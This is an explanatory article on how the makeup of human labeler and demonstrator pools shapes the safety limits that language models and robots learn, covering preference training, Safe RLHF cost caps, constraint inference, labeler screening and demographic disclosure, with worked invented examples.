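# Who demonstrates and labels for AI systems, and how the makeup of that group shapes the limits the systems learn

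## How labels and demonstrations become limits on what an AI system does

AI systems learn part of what they must not do from people. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay *labelers* (also called annotators or raters) to judge sample outputs, for example as safe or unsafe. Developers of robots record *demonstrators* performing tasks for the robots to imitate. Demonstrators who perform the task by controlling a robot are called *teleoperators*. All the labelers or demonstrators behind one dataset are its *pool*. The *target population* is the people whose judgments the system ought to reflect, such as its users or a country's adults.

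An AI system trained on labels or recorded demonstrations learns limits on its behavior that nobody wrote down, called *learned constraints*. Anyone can read and dispute a written rule such as "never give out a home address", but a learned constraint is encoded in the model's numerical weights. Exactly where the limit falls between acceptable and unacceptable behavior depends on who did the labeling or demonstrating, and those people are seldom a representative sample of the people the system affects. Whether that matters in a given case depends on how training works, which differs considerably between labels and demonstrations.

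### Preference training

Most language models get their manners from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, using people's preferences between outputs as the signal to train on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the usual procedure into phases. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeler picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score $r$, so that the predicted probability of a labeler preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

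$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. In the last phase, reinforcement learning (trial and error with the score as reward) adjusts the language model toward high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the language model from moving far from where it started, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training text.

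Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They showed that the reward can be calculated from the probabilities of the language model that solves the reinforcement learning phase perfectly. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward equals $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the trained model's probability for the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The extra term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can train the language model directly on the labelers' choices, raising the probability of the answers they preferred relative to the ones they rejected.

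In their standard form, both methods assume that a single underlying reward produced every labeler's choices. If two groups of labelers want different things, the methods cannot represent that difference, so they treat the disagreement as noise around one score.

### From safety labels to a cost limit

A single score also combines helpfulness and harm. A model that fully answers a question about how to become a serial killer is more helpful and more harmful than one that refuses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two. Their labelers first marked each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and unsafe otherwise. They then compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Splitting the question made the labelers more consistent. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness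 judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The harm judgments train a *cost model*, which predicts how unacceptable an output is. The comparisons tell it which of two answers is worse, and the safe/unsafe marks fix the zero point of its scale. An answer with cost $C$ has a predicted probability $\sigma(C)$ of being on the harmful side, so a cost of 0 means even odds and a cost of −3 means about 5%. Training then solves

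$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[C(x,y)] \le d .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's adjustable weights, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the model's answer, $R$ for the reward model's score, $C$ for the cost model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over prompts and answers. The threshold $d$ is the highest average cost the developers will tolerate. This notation is from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which restates the method. Dai and colleagues put $d$ on the other side of the inequality with the opposite sign. In the notation used here, they set the cap at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two. To enforce the cap, training maximizes $R - \lambda\,(C - d)$, raising the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost is above $d$ and lowering it once the cost is below.

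The cap applies to an average, so some answers can exceed it as long as others make up for them. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to keep every answer's cost below zero, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors that tighten or simplify this step: HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO enforces the limit with supervised learning. These methods change how the limit is enforced but do not determine whose idea of harm it reflects.

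Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. But the project's crowdworkers also decided which of the evaluation answers counted as harmful, so the figure measures success by their standards. A different public might have drawn the line elsewhere, and readers could not tell that from the figure.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose that people in group A flag a certain output as unsafe 30% of the time and people in group B flag it 70% of the time. The pool is 80% group A. A cost model that learns the pool's average will predict

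$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38,$$

which is below a cut-off of 0.5, and so the output passes. Now let the target population be 40% group A. Its average is

$$0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.54,$$

and the output fails. Nobody labeled carelessly, and nobody changed their mind. On the scale of Safe RLHF, and considering the safe/unsafe marks alone, the cost goes from about −0.49 to about +0.16. With an average cap of zero, an output that ought to have used up some of the model's allowance for harm would instead add to it.

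In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use the standard method of calculating a population's answer, which is to multiply each group's answer by the group's share of the population and add the results. They warn that a model can match the population's answer while getting the groups' answers wrong. In their example, two equal groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that reverses these rates still matches the overall 50%.

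### From demonstrations to prohibitions

A robot can learn limits from demonstrations without labels. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. An owner is unlikely to state this rule, but people demonstrating these tasks don't break plates, and an algorithm can try to infer the rule from their behavior. If the demonstrators passed up an easier way to do the job, that way may have been off limits.

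Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Their method starts with a model of an agent under no special constraint, one that simply wants to reach its goal by a short path, say. Such an agent takes path $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is the reward the path earns; good paths are likely and bad ones are merely rare. A candidate constraint $C$ (in this section of the theory, a set of forbidden states or actions and not a cost) deletes every path that breaks it, and the surviving paths share out the probability. For a set $D$ of $N$ recorded demonstrations this gives

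$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in D} e^{R(\xi)},$$

provided that no demonstration breaks $C$; if one does, the probability is zero. $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all the paths that $C$ still allows. The product on the right is the same whatever $C$ is, so the only way to make the recordings more probable is to shrink $Z(C)$. The best constraint is therefore the one that forbids as much *expected* behavior as possible without touching anything the demonstrators did. The algorithm adds such constraints one at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold.

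In a second invented example, a warehouse robot learns from 30 recordings of workers carrying boxes. An unconstrained agent would use a shortcut between two shelves in 20% of its runs, but none of the recordings includes it. The probability of this is $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.001, if the shortcut is allowed, and 1 if it is forbidden. Assuming a prohibition therefore makes the recordings about 800 times more likely, so the algorithm adopts it. But the shortcut is safe. The workers avoided it because they all trained under one supervisor, who preferred the longer route, and the robot treats their shared habit as a prohibition.

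The calculation went wrong because the formula multiplies the demonstrations together as though each were independent evidence. Thirty people who learned the same routine from the same supervisor are closer to one observation than to 30. Recording another hundred of them would only raise the probability the algorithm assigns to the wrong conclusion.

If one worker from another warehouse had taken the shortcut even once, the algorithm would not have learned to forbid it, because the method rules out any constraint that a demonstration breaks. Scobee and Sastry point out that the algorithm can learn a real constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one careless demonstrator can keep it from learning a limit that everyone else observed. The algorithm also doesn't forbid every action missing from the demonstrations. If an unconstrained agent would use the shortcut in only 1% of runs,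 the probability that it would not appear in 30 recordings is 0.74, so its absence doesn't show that it is forbidden.

False prohibitions have also appeared in small experiments. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm found the obstacle, but it also marked three squares that had no obstacle as forbidden. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated demonstrators with different tastes. An agent that liked grass made ten trips across a six-by-six grid, and an agent that liked rocks made ten more, with water off limits to both. Their algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden. It also marked several ordinary squares that neither agent had any reason to visit, since mixing two groups prevents false prohibitions only in places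 where at least one of them goes.

Kim and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of the approach, which tends to forbid whatever the demonstrator did not do rather than what is unsafe. If two constraints differ only in places the demonstrator never went, the recordings cannot show which is correct. The researchers' remedy is to record many different tasks in the same surroundings, because a person who must both serve food and wash up will pass through more of the kitchen. This helps with gaps left by the task, but it would help less with habits that people carry from task to task, which a pool of similar people is likely to share.

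Newer algorithms still assume that demonstrators get as much reward as the constraints allow, at least compared with small changes to what they did. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, sort the field into two families. Constrained inverse optimal control tests demonstrations against equations that any optimal path must satisfy, and usually requires knowing the machine's physics in advance. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can work without the physics but often requires experimenting, sometimes unsafely. Zhang and colleagues combine the two. Their system learns the physics from the demonstrations, generates nearby behavior that would have earned more reward, and uses it as examples of what the constraint forbids. In simulated robot tasks, it outperformed earlier methods that also avoid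 experimenting. The warehouse workers violate the assumption about reward, because the shortcut they left unused would have earned more. Such a system would therefore count the shortcut as forbidden.

### When the pool leaves an imprint

The makeup of a pool shapes a learned constraint only if the pool differs from the target population, the over- or underrepresented groups judge or act differently from the rest, and training preserves that difference.

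With two groups, the first two requirements multiply. In the labeling example, the gap between the pool's average and the population's is the difference in group A's share times the difference in flagging rates:

$$(0.8 - 0.4) \times (0.3 - 0.7) = -0.16 .$$

If either factor is zero, so is the gap. A pool made up entirely of 25-year-olds does no harm on questions where age makes no difference, nor does deep disagreement between young and old if the pool has them in the right proportions. Knowing only that a pool is "80% group A", or only that groups disagree, therefore establishes little.

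The effect of a 16-point gap on training depends partly on how developers combine the labels. Suppose they collect many labels per output and keep only the majority's verdict. They then discard the objections of the 38% and record the output as safe, with no sign of disagreement. If the pool flags another output at a rate of 5% and the population would flag it at 10%, the same rule removes the discrepancy, because both majorities would call it safe. Majority voting therefore exaggerates differences near the 50% cut-off and hides those far from it.

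Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this last link by simulation. They took 3,000 tweets with real labels for offensive language and invented a population in which half the people were more likely to flag a tweet and half were less likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Then they trained the same small language model on labels from balanced and unbalanced pools of these people. When two-thirds or three-quarters of the pool came from the group less likely to flag, the model's *calibration* got worse: its predicted probabilities moved away from the true proportion of people who would flag a tweet, and more so as the difference between the groups grew. Its accuracy on the yes-or-no question barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which labelers flagged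 much less often, the pattern did not appear across the full set of tweets, though there were signs of it among the tweets that split labelers most evenly.

Eckman and colleagues built the group difference into the data, so their simulation is evidence only about how such a difference passes from labels to a model. It can't establish whether real groups differ by 5 points or by 30, and a tweet classifier is very different from a chatbot trained under a cost limit.

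### What a representative pool has to match

Calls for a representative pool can mean several different things. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word's uses from "typical" through "in the same proportions as the population" to "covering the full range". They also describe an old dispute among statisticians over whether to select a sample at random or match it to the population on known traits such as age. Random selection protects, on average, even against differences that nobody thought to measure, though any single sample may turn out badly. Matching guarantees the right proportions only for the traits used. No sample can match the population on every variable, so a claim that a pool is representative has to name the traits.

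A cost model learns something like an average, so each group's share of the pool matters, and a developer who knows those shares can correct for them with *post-stratification weights* (a group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool). Constraint inference, by contrast, depends only on whether anyone ever took the shortcut, so coverage matters more than proportions, and weights cannot make up for a demonstration that nobody gave.

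Some pools of labelers don't need to represent the public. Toxicologists, for example, are probably the right choice for questions about poisons, even though they are a poor sample of the public. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles labelers may play. They may stand in for the designers, applying the designers' standards to more cases than the designers have time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact, which requires expertise, or about what a community believes, which requires only an ordinary cross-section. Or they may hold some authority of their own to decide how the system behaves, which Coyne argues only a random or representative group could have.

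Developers often don't state which role their labelers play, but hiring practices can reveal it. Dai and colleagues started with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the research team's answer keys at least 90% of the time. Coyne considers testing labelers against the designers' own answers a sign of the stand-in role. The test is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it screened out people who disagreed with the researchers along with people who were careless. Even if the 200 candidates had mirrored a country's adults, the 70 who remained might not have.

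## Finding out who labeled the safety data

To compare a pool of labelers with its target population, readers need to know who was in the pool, and developers seldom publish that. By one count, only eight safety datasets report both their labelers' demographics and their geography. Readers can still piece together a fairly detailed picture of the labelers for a few early projects. The number of labelers usually appears in the main text of the paper. Screening tests, pay and the results of any survey of the labelers tend to be in an appendix, often next to the labeling instructions. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents of six families of language models for such details and compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

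### Five early pools

The best-documented pools of labelers date from 2022 and 2023. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI) describes the contractors behind InstructGPT, a retrained version of GPT-3. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) asked people to chat with a model and pick the more helpful of two replies, or to provoke it and pick the more harmful one. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports on nearly 39,000 attempts to provoke a model into exposing its faults, a practice called red teaming. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. *BeaverTails*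 (Ji and colleagues, 2023) provides safety labels for more than 330,000 pairs of questions and answers.

| Data | Labelers | Recruitment and country | Screening | Age | Sex | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 40, of whom 19 answered a survey | Upwork and Scale AI; 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American by nationality | About 75% agreement with researchers, plus a writing test | 74% under 35 | 50% male, 44% female | 89% with a degree |
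| Anthropic, regular ("select") workers, 2022 | About 30, of whom 28 answered | Mechanical Turk (US only) and Upwork | Quality and variety of writing | 46% under 35 | 54% male, 46% female | 71% with a degree |
| Anthropic, red teaming, 2022 | 324, of whom 115 answered | 307 from Mechanical Turk, 17 from Upwork, all in the US | No test of agreement | 25% under 35 | 47% male, 52% female | 64% with a degree |
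| Sparrow, 2022 | Demographics given as percentages only | Online platform; UK residents with English as first language | At least 75% on comprehension checks | 48% under 35 | 45% male, 54% female | All with a degree, as required |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | 70, chosen from about 200 | Labeling firm AIJet Data; a comparison with Beijing's minimum wage implies China | At least 90% agreement with researchers, plus an English test | None given | None given | All college-educated |

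The models trained on these pools' labels are long out of date. The pools still matter because later developers published less about theirs, and because the figures show what can go wrong when someone tries to work out who was in a pool.

Some of the percentages rest on very few people. The 22% of InstructGPT labelers reported as Filipino were about four of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey. Among all 40 labelers, the share could have been anywhere from 10%, if there were no other Filipinos, to more than 60%, if everyone who didn't answer was Filipino. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't narrow the range much.

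The survey categories can also mislead. Chalkidis places 53% of the InstructGPT labelers in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. In the original paper, 53% is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and 17% is the share with American nationality. The published survey results don't include where anyone lived. Even the 53% is hard to interpret, because the list of ethnicities has no entry for South Asians. As many respondents were Bangladeshi as Filipino, and the Bangladeshis probably picked the nearest available option. Anyone reconstructing a pool should copy the wording of the question from the original table along with the answer.

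A survey also counts each worker once, however many labels they contributed to the training data. Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 of their roughly 300 workers had made about 80% of the attacks. Because their survey was anonymous, they couldn't tell which respondents had made the most attacks, or whether people of different backgrounds attacked the model differently.

An invented example shows how far the two counts can diverge. Suppose 120 of 300 workers (40%) are 45 or older, but only 5 of the 50 busiest are. That leaves 115 older workers among the other 250, or 46%. If the busiest 50 make 80% of the attacks and everyone within each group does an equal amount, the older workers' share of the attacks is

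$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.46 \approx 0.17 .$$

They are 40% of the people and contribute 17% of the data.

Bai and colleagues surveyed two groups of Anthropic's labelers: "select" workers, who regularly received high-priority tasks, and a general group who mostly did red teaming. The general group's answers match those in Ganguli and colleagues' paper person for person, so the two papers apparently report the same survey. In the general group, 39% were 45 or older, compared with 3 of the 28 select workers (11%). White workers made up 82% of the general group and 68% of the select group. The general group's figures therefore don't accurately describe the select workers, who did much of the work.

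In BeaverTails, different people supplied the questions and the labels. Ji and colleagues took questions from the red teaming that the American workers did for Anthropic and from a safety test for Chinese models, and had their own team judge a model's answers. The team decided what counted as unsafe, but only on topics that other people had raised, so a description of the pool has to cover both the question writers and the labelers.

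### What screening adds

Screening changes a pool of labelers in ways that a table of ages and nationalities doesn't show. OpenAI's candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, and write replies to delicate prompts that the researchers scored at 6 out of 7 or better. These cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective. OpenAI also wanted a team that could recognize offensive speech about many kinds of people. For legal reasons it couldn't hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging such speech. Hiring for this breadth can conflict with hiring people who agree with OpenAI's own staff.

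To see how, take an invented pool of 200 candidates, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Everyone in group A gives the researchers' answer to any test question 95% of the time. Half of group B does the same. The other half sees some of the questions differently and matches the researchers 75% of the time. The test has 20 questions, and candidates need 18 matching answers, which is 90%. The chance of passing is

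$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=18}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k},$$

where $p$ is the chance of matching on one question and $k$ is the number of matches. This comes to 92% for $p = 0.95$ and 9% for $p = 0.75$. On average, then, 92 people from group A pass, along with 46 of the like-minded half of group B and fewer than 5 of the dissenting half. Dissenters were a quarter of the candidates and are about 3% of the people hired.

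The demographic table would show only that group B had shrunk from 50% to about 35%. A developer might try to correct this with a post-stratification weight that brings group B back to half. The dissenters would then carry about 4.5% of the weight instead of 25%, because most of the people left in group B think like group A, and weighting by group membership can't restore opinions that the test removed.

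None of the five real projects published pass rates by group, so how much of this happened in them is unknown. The risk was probably greatest for BeaverTails, which used the 90% threshold and appears to have had the same team as Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF. Ji and colleagues dealt with the labelers only through AIJet Data, which recruited them and passed on their questions, almost daily at some points. The researchers sampled at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

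Part of that rise came from a clearer task. Labelers had been judging safety and ranking the answers together, and agreement improved by about 15% when the researchers split the job and had them go through 14 categories of harm first. But some of the early disagreement was about how an AI system should handle marijuana legalization and gun control, where a difference of opinion is at least as plausible an explanation as confusion. Ji and colleagues warned that their labelers' similar cultural backgrounds might narrow the range of preferences in the data.

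Sparrow's screening was less strict. Its raters worked through 5 to 10 practice tasks with explanations, and the researchers used data only from those who passed at least 75% of checks meant to have obvious answers. Such a test is less likely to exclude people for their values, although the researchers decided which answers were obvious. But the researchers also required a university degree, which excluded most British adults before any test began.

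Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges, so they read samples of the most prolific workers' chats and kept the people they liked. They didn't screen for agreement, and the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. This method leaves more room for dissent than a 90% threshold does, but selecting for sophisticated English prose probably favors people with certain schooling or first languages. It may explain some of the difference between the select and general workers, though about half of the select group came from Upwork, a different platform with its own population. The researchers had an even looser basis for restricting Mechanical Turk recruitment to the United States. Spot checks gave them the impression that international workers produced worse data, but they did no systematic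 study.

Even projects designed for diversity use filters of this kind. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes DIVE, a set of safety judgments on AI-generated images. The researchers balanced the raters by gender, age and ethnicity, but also required them to have at least a technical or community college education, speak fluent English, live in the US or UK, and have an approval rating of 95 or above from earlier jobs on the recruiting platform. The dataset therefore has no judgments from people with less education.

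### Who writes the rule and who applies it

The makeup of a labeler pool matters only for the decisions that developers leave to labelers. For the chatbot Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules, including bans on threatening statements and on giving financial advice. They based the rules about harm on published research and consulted an in-house lawyer about medical, legal and financial advice. Each rater then received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it did. Raters had no way to say that a rule was misguided or that an important one was missing. They could interpret vague rules, however, and they agreed with each other least on some of the subtler ones, such as the ban on microaggressions.

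The BeaverTails guidelines are more specific. Under violent crime, they list arson, street shootings and encouraging users to participate in demonstrations. A labeler who considers a protest march harmless would still have to mark an answer encouraging users to join one as unsafe. Recruiting labelers from 20 more countries wouldn't change that label as long as they followed the instructions, so somebody would have to rewrite the guideline.

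Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined and let the workers decide which reply was worse. The workers came closer to writing the rule as well as applying it, so the makeup of the group had more influence. Leaving the term undefined also made judgments less consistent. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks for success, their agreement with each other and with the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the five-point rating to a yes or no raised agreement to 0.49.

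The same labelers can also produce different limits if their instructions change. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. A survey of the labelers would not have shown this change, so someone reconstructing the pool also needs the instructions that were in force when the labels were made.

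It is often harder to find out who chose the rules than who applied them. Chalkidis concludes that in all six model families the development team most likely set the objectives on its company's behalf, but this is undocumented for three of them. OpenAI was relatively open about who influenced its work. The InstructGPT paper lists the researchers' own preferences as an influence, and the GPT-4 report acknowledges that OpenAI's way of recruiting outside researchers probably favored risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

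### Who labels now

Developers have published less about their labelers since 2023. Chalkidis reviewed documents published up to August 2025 on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Nearly everything he could find about labelers came from the first papers in each series.

He found nothing about who the labelers were for GPT-4 and its successors through GPT-5, or how OpenAI chose them. For Gemma and Qwen, he found nothing about labelers at all. Meta described the tests it gave the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2, but not their number or demographics. For Llama 4, it mentioned only human-generated data from vendors. Google said it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for certain data projects, but did not say whether these include the preference data that trains Gemini. Anthropic disclosed with Claude 3, and again with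 Claude 4, that it uses several "data work platforms" to engage and manage workers. These disclosures describe the kind of work people do for Claude, but not where they live or how many there are.

When a technical report leaves out the makeup of a company's labeling pool, outsiders can't check it, though the company may still consider it. Journalists have filled in some of the gaps. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama, to label descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for a filter that detects such text. Those workers don't appear in the InstructGPT survey, in which the only African nationality is Zimbabwean. A company can have several pools for different parts of its safety work, and a published table may describe only one of them.

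Demand has also grown for specialists. Recruiting marketplaces such as Mercor supply AI laboratories with doctors, lawyers and other professionals who write and grade answers in their own fields. Specialists are well suited to factual questions such as drug doses, but using them to judge what is offensive replaces one narrow group with another that is richer and more educated. The laboratory documents that Chalkidis surveyed give no figures for how safety labeling is divided between outsourced workers and specialists, so nobody outside the laboratories can tell which group influences the labels more.

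In China, too, the work is spread over several occupations. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming there, including employees of technology companies, outsourced workers, product managers, and engineers who did red teaming as part of another job. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Seventeen volunteers can't establish the proportions in the industry, but they show that the labelers needn't be a single group with a single employer.

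Language models increasingly do the labeling themselves. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles, the constitution, and instruct a model to produce answers that comply with them. Training then favors those answers over ones written without the principles. Newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, go through a similar process, with a model also writing the example reasoning. Meta reported that most of Llama 3's later training data came from models.

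This shifts influence from the people who apply a rule to the people who write it. When 40 contractors do the labeling, an unusual opinion about one answer affects a few labels, whereas a sentence in a constitution can affect every label the model produces. Company staff normally write the constitution, though they borrow from elsewhere. Claude's early constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included instructions to consider non-Western perspectives. Chalkidis thinks a later clause on disability rights most likely came from a study of what members of the public thought an AI system's principles should be. If so, outsiders contributed to the rule, which most labelers never get to do.

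Human labelers are still needed when a model does the labeling, because somebody has to check its labels, usually by measuring how well they agree with people's. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4, a classifier trained on their data and their human team all judge answers from four language models. The judges largely agreed about the models that behaved well and disagreed more about the two that often gave unsafe answers. But the human team consisted of the same screened labelers who had made the dataset, so, as with the evaluation in Safe RLHF, a high score would show only agreement with them. When a model makes the labels, an account of who is in the pool therefore has to include the people who wrote its instructions and the people whose judgments were used to check it.

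### What to record about a pool

A developer starting a new dataset can avoid most of these problems by keeping a few records from the beginning:

- how many people applied, passed the screening and stayed, with pass rates for each group
- who wrote the prompts, the rules and the answer key, and which version of the instructions each label followed
- a random identifier for each labeler, attached to every label, so that groups can be counted by labels as well as by people
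- age, sex, education, languages and relevant expertise, with the exact wording of the questions and the number who didn't answer
- country of birth and country of longest residence
- for labels made by a model, its name and version, its instructions, and the human labels used to check it

Some of this information takes almost no effort to collect. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), an image-evaluation project that recruited through Prolific, by June 2025 researchers could export each participant's age, sex, ethnicity, country of birth, country of residence, nationality and fluent languages from the platform. But some entries had expired, and researchers who hadn't filtered participants by ethnicity received only five broad ethnic categories. Such categories can also change meaning when researchers merge them. DIVE's "South Asian" group combines Prolific's South Asian and Southeast Asian participants,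 and its "East Asian" group includes people from the Middle East. If researchers keep the original answers, later users can undo a merger that doesn't suit their question.

Projects most often record the country where a labeler lives now, because recruiting platforms filter by it and labor law depends on it. *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming project that recorded ethnicity, gender, disability, age and religion, included only US residents "for logistical reasons". But current residence is a weak sign of culture. A labeler who grew up in Manila, moved to Texas at 30 and became an American citizen at 36 is American by both residence and nationality, but she learned what counts as rude, dangerous or indecent in the Philippines, her country of birth. Nationality can also mislead in the other direction, since people can inherit it from parents who left a country long ago.

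Country of birth is a poor guide to the norms of someone who left Manila at the age of two, so it is worth also asking labelers which country they have lived in longest. Matching answers give a reasonable indication of where a person's norms were formed, and when the answers differ, researchers can test which one better predicts the labels. Both measures are crude, because a country contains many cultures.

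All of this puts labelers' privacy at risk. In InstructGPT's team of 40, only one survey respondent was Zimbabwean and only one was Uruguayan. If OpenAI had published each person's answers together, along with their age, education and every judgment about sexual or political content, a colleague could easily have identified those two. Employers and governments might also be interested, particularly in labelers' religion or sexual orientation. Anthropic avoided this risk by making its survey anonymous, but as a result it could not check whether its labelers' backgrounds affected their work.

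As a compromise, the developer can give each labeler a random identifier, keep the demographic answers in a separate file, and give access only to researchers who need to link them to labels. It can then publish broader groups, with ages in ten-year bands and countries combined into *cultural zones*, clusters of countries whose people give similar answers in the World Values Survey. The only Uruguayan would then be in a Latin American group with the Brazilian and the Colombian, though a colleague might still guess which of the three a record belongs to. In a pool of 40, data detailed enough to study culture will often also be enough to identify someone, and labelers should know that before they decide whether to answer.

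## Testing whether groups label the same material differently

Researchers ask many people from each group in a pool to label the same items, because knowing the pool's makeup isn't enough to tell whether its groups judge differently. If Indian labelers judged one batch of conversations and American labelers judged another, a gap between their answers could come from the people or from the conversations, and later analysis couldn't reliably separate the two.

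Even when two groups label the same items, comparing percentages can mislead. Suppose each group has 20 people who each label 350 conversations, and one group flags 5 percentage points more of them as unsafe. That gap would almost certainly be real if each group's 7,000 labels were independent. They aren't, because each person contributes 350 of them and some people flag far more than others, whatever their group. If personal flagging rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, two groups of 20 drawn from the same population will often differ by 5 or 6 points by chance. Having each person label another thousand conversations wouldn't help, because the problem is that each group has too few people.

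### Separating the item, the person and the group

A *multilevel model* is a regression that gives every item and every labeler a term of its own, alongside the terms for groups. For ratings on a scale, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, use a model that amounts to

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_D^{\top} D_i + \beta_C^{\top} C_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij} .$$

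$H_{ij}$ is the rating that labeler $i$ gives item $j$, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline rating. $v_j$ is the item's effect, which is high for a conversation that alarms nearly everyone, and $u_i$ is the labeler's personal strictness. $D_i$ and $C_i$ are lists of zeros and ones that record the labeler's demographic groups (age, gender, ethnicity) and cultural zone, and the coefficients $\beta_D$ and $\beta_C$ give the average shift for each group. $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains, such as an accidental click or one person's peculiar reaction to one item. For yes-or-no labels, the logistic function $\sigma$ converts a similar sum into a probability.

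Researchers fit the model without the group terms and then with them. Extra terms always improve the fit a little, so a likelihood ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. If some people are strict partly because of their age or culture, the group terms account for that part of the difference, and the variance of $u_i$, the *between-labeler variance*, falls. The size of the fall measures the size of the effect. A fall of 5% means that group membership accounts for about a twentieth of the differences in strictness between labelers.

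### What DICES showed about age, race and gender

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) for tests of this kind. It contains short conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part, DICES-990, 173 labelers from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 labelers judging each one. In the other, DICES-350, 123 Americans each labeled all 350 conversations. Both parts have far more labels per conversation than most labeling projects, which collect three to five per item.

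Labelers answered 16 or 24 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, political positions and endorsements of brands or celebrities. A single "yes" made the labeler's overall verdict "unsafe", so "unsafe" has a much broader meaning in DICES than in everyday use.

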